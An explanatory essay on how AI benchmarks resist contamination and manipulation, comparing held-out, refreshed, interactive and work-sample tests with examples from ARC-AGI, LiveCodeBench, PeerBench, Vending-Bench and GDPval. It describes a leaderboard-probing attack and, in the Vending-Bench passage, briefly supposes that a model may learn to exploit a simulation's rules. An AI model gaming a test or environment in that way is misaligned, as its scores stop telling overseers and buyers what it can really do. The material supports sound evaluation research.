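Evaluators can give models unfamiliar tasks by keeping the tasks secret or releasing new ones regularly. They can also put a model in an environment that responds to its actions, or ask professionals to write and mark samples of real work. Each design protects a score from some pressures but not others.

### Held-out tests

In a held-out test, the evaluator hides the tasks from developers and the public, and usually publishes only a total score. A model can't memorise answers that never reach its training data. But most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. For this reason, ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 while Anthropic stored users' requests for 30 days.

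ARC Prize keeps two secret sets of puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which carry some risk of leakage because they have passed through commercial services, and 120 fully private ones. Competitors submit their whole system, which runs without internet access, so the puzzles cannot leak.

In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that was limited to twelve hours on four graphics processors. Frieder had to compress an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit those limits.

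In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*. The previous year's winner scored 24.03% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Leaked answers are very unlikely to explain Chen's result. But the competition, which is the best-protected test, cannot compare the products most buyers are choosing between, such as Claude and GPT-6, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have to hand over their models.

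Secrecy also does not stop developers from training models on similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles would then be much like those it had trained on. The foundation suspects that this has happened, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles contained only numbers and the prompt did not name the benchmark, but the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. The model had evidently trained on ARC material, though this does not show that it had seen any hidden puzzle.

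Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose running AI tests like university entrance exams. Every model would face secret questions in the same sealed and monitored environment, and each round would replace a fixed share of the questions. They have built a prototype called PeerBench, which works as follows:

1. A contributor writes a test and its scoring program, and registers a digital fingerprint of both, so that nobody can change them later without detection.
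2. The contributor runs the test on every registered model and stores the answers.
3. At least three reviewers see small parts of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The test counts towards the models' scores until newer tests push it out. PeerBench then publishes all of it, and never uses it again for new models.

Better tests count for more. A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality rating, plus up to 0.6 for the contributor's reputation. An established contributor's test has a weight of 2.0 if it gets the top rating and 0.6 if reviewers rate it at 0. A contributor with a good reputation could therefore still affect the ranking by submitting many mediocre tests.

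The prototype is also less secure than the exam it imitates. Models answer from their developers' own servers, and PeerBench scores each new model as soon as it arrives. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that if a developer entered one model in March and another in June, the second could have trained on questions that the first received. Testing all models on the same day with single-use questions would be safer, but developers would have to wait for the next exam, question writers would have to keep producing new questions, and models from different exam days would be harder to compare.

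Outsiders can't check whether a secret test's questions favour some models over others. Wohnig and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept questions that a chosen group of models had failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of all possible questions, and whether A gets a question right is unrelated to whether B does. If the organisers remove every question that A answers correctly, A scores 0% on the rest and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. Publishing old questions lets outsiders find such a bias, but only after the scores have influenced people.

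### How repeated submissions reveal the answers

A leaderboard can leak a test's answers even if nobody sees them. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and anyone can submit a list of answers and learn its score. An attacker submits 400 lists of random answers. Lists that score above 50% have slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the attacker can flip every answer in the lists that score below 50% so that they do too. For each question, the attacker then takes the most common answer across the 400 lists.

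With *k* lists and *n* questions, the expected score of the combined list is about

Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*)))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For 400 lists and 1,000 questions, that is 69%. The attacker has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on new questions. An honest developer that keeps adjusting a model to a hidden test can produce a milder version of the same effect.

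Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives less away. The organiser sets a margin, such as 1 point, and follows three steps for each submission:

1. Score it on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the best score is 70%, a submission that gets 70.6% leaves the leaderboard unchanged, and the developer learns only that it did not gain more than a point. A submission that gets 71.4% raises the posted score to 71%. In the attack above, a margin of 5 points would give the attacker almost no useful feedback, because fewer than one random list in 1,000 would score above 55%.

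The method comes with a guarantee. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *t* the number of submissions and *η* the margin. The probability that the published score differs from the true score of the best submission by more than *ε* + *η* is at most

exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) ln(4*t*/*η*) + 1)

The number of submissions matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. For an organiser to be 95% sure that the error is below 10 points, with *ε* and *η* both at 5 points, the formula requires about 50,000 tasks for 1,000 submissions and about 81,000 for a million. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

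Language-model benchmarks usually have a few hundred tasks, so this guarantee is of little use to them. It covers the worst case, however, and the method may do much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard and a Ladder leaderboard, the ordinary one quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. The two hardly differed on submissions from a real Kaggle contest, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

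Competitors can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a developer entered 27 versions of a model as separate competitors, as Meta did on Arena, the organiser would need about 27 times as many tasks. The Ladder also controls only the scores it returns, so it can't help once a developer has the questions.

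### Refreshed tests

The tasks in a refreshed test can be public because evaluators count only those released after a model's training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. The model writes a program for each problem, and the score is the share of programs that pass every test case.

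New questions protect against leaked answers only for a while. The American mathematics competition AIME sets new problems every February, so AIME 2025 was a fresh test that spring, but a model that finished training in the autumn could have learned the solutions from the internet. Developers still used AIME 2025 in almost half of that year's launch announcements. An evaluator also has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date for the training data and stop the model from searching the internet during the test.

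Fresh tasks are scarce, so chance has a larger effect on scores. Suppose contest sites publish 30 suitable problems a month, and an evaluator tests a model two months after its training data ended. With only 60 problems, a score of 70% has a standard error of 5.9 points, compared with 2.0 points for 500 problems. Waiting longer would provide more problems, but buyers want scores at launch.

Scores from different months are hard to compare because the difficulty of the problems changes. Suppose Model A scores 70% on problems from the first quarter, and Model B scores 75% on problems from the second. If the second set was 8 points easier, A would have scored 78% on it, so B is worse despite its higher score. A developer could also pick a favourable range of dates and still report an accurate score.

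Evaluators can adjust for differences in difficulty between test sets by rerunning older models on each new set. If several old models all gain about 8 points, the new set is probably easier by that amount. Rerunning models costs money, and developers sometimes withdraw the older ones. Evaluators can also test all models only on tasks newer than any of their training data, but fewer tasks remain when the latest model has more recent training data.

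LiveCodeBench Pro, a successor launched in June 2025, compares models with human contestants. It collects problems from Codeforces and international contests, often before anyone has posted solutions. Codeforces estimates each problem's difficulty from how well human competitors did, so models that solved different problems can be rated on the same scale. At launch, the best model working without extra tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Three months later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, so evaluators have to keep finding harder problems as well as newer ones.

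OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench is also a refreshed test, because it uses only recent software flaws. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, gets new questions every month, but Wohnig and colleagues point out that this depends on one team's willingness to keep writing them.

### Interactive tests

In an interactive test, the model acts over many steps, and the environment responds to each action. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and 55 fully private games to decide the competition.

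The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize found that random search could easily beat some games in an early preview, so the designers now reject any level that random moves win more than once in 10,000 tries.

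ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how the score rewards efficient play. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the level earns

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a maximum slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A model that never finishes the last level cannot get full marks, however well it plays the others. The final score is the average over all games.

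### One game, step by step

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and shows what can be learned from such a score. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attempts a seven-level game called ka59.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified two characters and two targets in level 1. It then tried clicking and wrongly concluded that a click teleports the active character. This theory was still good enough to complete level 1, which took the model 37 actions.

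Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push objects. Opus 4.7 instead extended its theory and tried to fill each target by clicking it. The clicks did not work, but the model never changed its approach, and the game ended at Level 2.

The model scored 2.04%. In a game with seven levels, the level weights add up to 28, so matching a typical successful player on level 1 alone earns 1/28, or 3.6%. The score implies that such a player needed about 28 actions, compared with the model's 37, because (28/37)² × 3.6% is roughly 2%. A test with only the first level would have recorded a fairly efficient success without revealing the misunderstanding behind it.

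People find the game hard too. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, lists ten attempts at ka59. Three people finished it, but five never got past level 2, and three of those did not complete a single level. When ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans", it means at least two people solved each one. The human baseline for the number of actions also comes only from people who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 60% is already well above an average person.

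ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline. It switched to the median after finding a level in which an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. The new baseline and a higher limit on level scores together raised results by about half a point.

### Current scores and the dispute over harnesses

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Faisal reports these results for December 2026:

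| Model | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness. OpenAI's model has a perfect score with an adapter that keeps a model's private reasoning between moves. These results include no adapter score for Fable 5.2, so they do not show which model is better when each runs in its best setup.

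ARC Prize at first wanted to avoid special harnesses altogether. It had hired researchers to build some based on three public games, then tested them on other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one of them, the "Duke harness", raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. Such a harness can contain much of the strategy for certain games, so a model's score with it partly reflects the work of the people who wrote it.

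OpenAI's adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

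Special training is harder to rule out. ARC Prize doesn't want its main leaderboard to reward models that practised on similar games, but it can't inspect the training data of closed models. It made the secret games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules, so that practice on imitations helps less. Still, the best score on the standard harness rose by about 80 points in nine months, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that rise came from practice on similar games.

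Before GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, the semi-private games had also passed through OpenAI's servers during tests of at least GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. Results on the fully private games would be more convincing, but commercial models are not tested on those.

According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files, and did not train on the test games. These results show that a system can score high without leaked questions. But the competitors built their systems for this contest, so the scores are poor evidence of how a general-purpose model handles something new.

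### Many paths, more luck, higher bills

Someone can cheat on an interactive test by memorising one winning sequence of moves, even though the test has no single correct answer. With six possible moves, there are about 60 million ways to play the first ten, and a click can land on any of 4,096 cells. But ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The large number of possible sequences helps against leaks only if the games are secret or change from one attempt to the next.

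The many steps in a game also make results less predictable. If a game takes 37 correct moves and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the game without a mistake 47% of the time. At 99%, it does so 69% of the time. A good player can recover from some mistakes, but other mistakes end the game, so two runs of the same model can differ widely.

The scores are also uncertain because there are only 55 semi-private games. If a model either won or lost each game, Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% would have a standard error of 5.3 points, and its 10.9-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra would have a standard error of about 8 points. Partial credit and a game-by-game comparison would reduce the error, so the lead may well be real, but one run is not enough to be sure of its size.

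The ranking of models that scored near zero was almost meaningless. In March, The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version of ARC Prize's paper puts Opus 4.6 ahead, 0.50% to 0.40%. Completing the first level of one more six-level game at a typical person's speed adds about 0.09 percentage points to the total, so a few easy levels or a small change in scoring could reverse the order.

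Repeated runs would settle such questions, but they are expensive. ARC Prize spent $26,098, or about $475 per game, to test GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness. Ten runs would cost more than $260,000. Testing at medium effort cost more than at maximum effort, $48,090, because the model needed many more moves, and the model scored 38.6%. The adapter was cheaper and performed better. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens in games that both setups solved.

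To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. This hardly affects the score, since a model that finished the level at that point would get only 4% for it.

Contests between models avoid replayed solutions, because the opponent's moves change the game. In August 2025, Google and Kaggle held a chess tournament for general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to nil in the final. Organisers can turn such results into ratings with the kind of formula Arena uses. These ratings are relative, so a model's rating can stay the same while every model improves. It can also depend on which opponents took part, since a model may beat one style of play and lose to another.

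Simulated businesses come closer to paid work. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the value of the business at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, but finished its worst run with $476, a loss of $24. A developer that published only its best run would hide the risk that an owner could lose money. Andon Labs also decides how the simulated customers and suppliers behave, and a model may learn to exploit those rules without becoming better at business.

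### Work samples

Most office work has no measure of success as easy to count as profit in a simulation. In a work-sample test, a model gets the sort of assignment a professional receives, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design, and experts judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's version, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public.

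Experts compare the model's work with that of a professional in their own occupation, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse. The usual score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work at least as good. This design improves construct validity, because the test resembles the work a customer would pay for. It's also harder to cheat with a memorised answer, since a good report can take many forms.

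GDPval makes models look better than they are by counting ties together with wins. Suppose two equally skilled professionals take the test and the judges call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each professional wins 40%, so each "wins or ties" 60%. At the same tie rate, a model that won or tied 50% would be clearly worse than the professionals, although 50% looks like equality.

Judgement also adds noise. OpenAI found that human experts agreed with each other on about 71% of comparisons. Its automatic grader, which saves the cost of experts, agreed with them on about 66%, close to the human level. But a grader can match people on average and still favour certain models' work.

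In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the experts' on 47.6% of tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 came second. The best score in later results was about 74%, and OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

That first table is good evidence that OpenAI did not design GDPval to make its own models win. But owning the test still lets OpenAI study the unpublished tasks, see how experts mark them, and leave a score out of an announcement, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. An outside owner could publish every model's score.

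Artificial Analysis runs a test of this kind, AA-Briefcase, on tasks that industry experts wrote. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol the highest rating of any model for the presentation of its slides and spreadsheets. But Sol met only 42% of the experts' criteria, while Claude Fable 5 met 56%. A single vote on which document is better could easily mix presentation with how well the document meets the criteria, so separate scores are more useful to a buyer.

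The choice of occupations also affects the result. GDPval selects them by their place in the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider this a mistake, and their test, *GDPx*, leaves out government, real estate and insurance in favour of fields where they expect AI to matter most. They worked with 14 specialist companies to write the tasks. The best model scored 12% when the test launched in November. The tasks and scoring differ from GDPval's, so this result is consistent with GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval. An employer in real estate would learn more from GDPval, and a chip designer more from GDPx.

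### The four designs compared

Evaluators can combine these designs. ARC-AGI-3 hides its interactive games, and PeerBench hides its tasks and replaces them. None of the designs prevents selective reporting by itself, because a developer can still leave a test out of its announcement. To prevent that, whoever runs the test has to publish every result.

| Design | Selective reporting | Test settings | Chance | Leakage | Cost |
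|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Possible unless the evaluator publishes every score | Equal if one body supervises all runs | Depends on the number of tasks; repeated submissions add bias | Strong protection offline, weaker on developers' servers | Secret tasks and secure computers |
| Refreshed tests | Developers can also choose favourable dates | No special protection | High, because few tasks are new enough | Strong protection at first, which then fades | A steady supply of new tasks |
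| Interactive tests | Developers can also choose the best run or harness | Very large effect on scores | High, because early mistakes affect later steps | Good protection if environments are secret or change | About $26,000 for one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Work samples | A developer that owns the test can stop reporting it | Tools and instructions affect the result | Experts often disagree | Open-ended answers are harder to memorise, but developers can practise on public tasks | Many hours of expert time |
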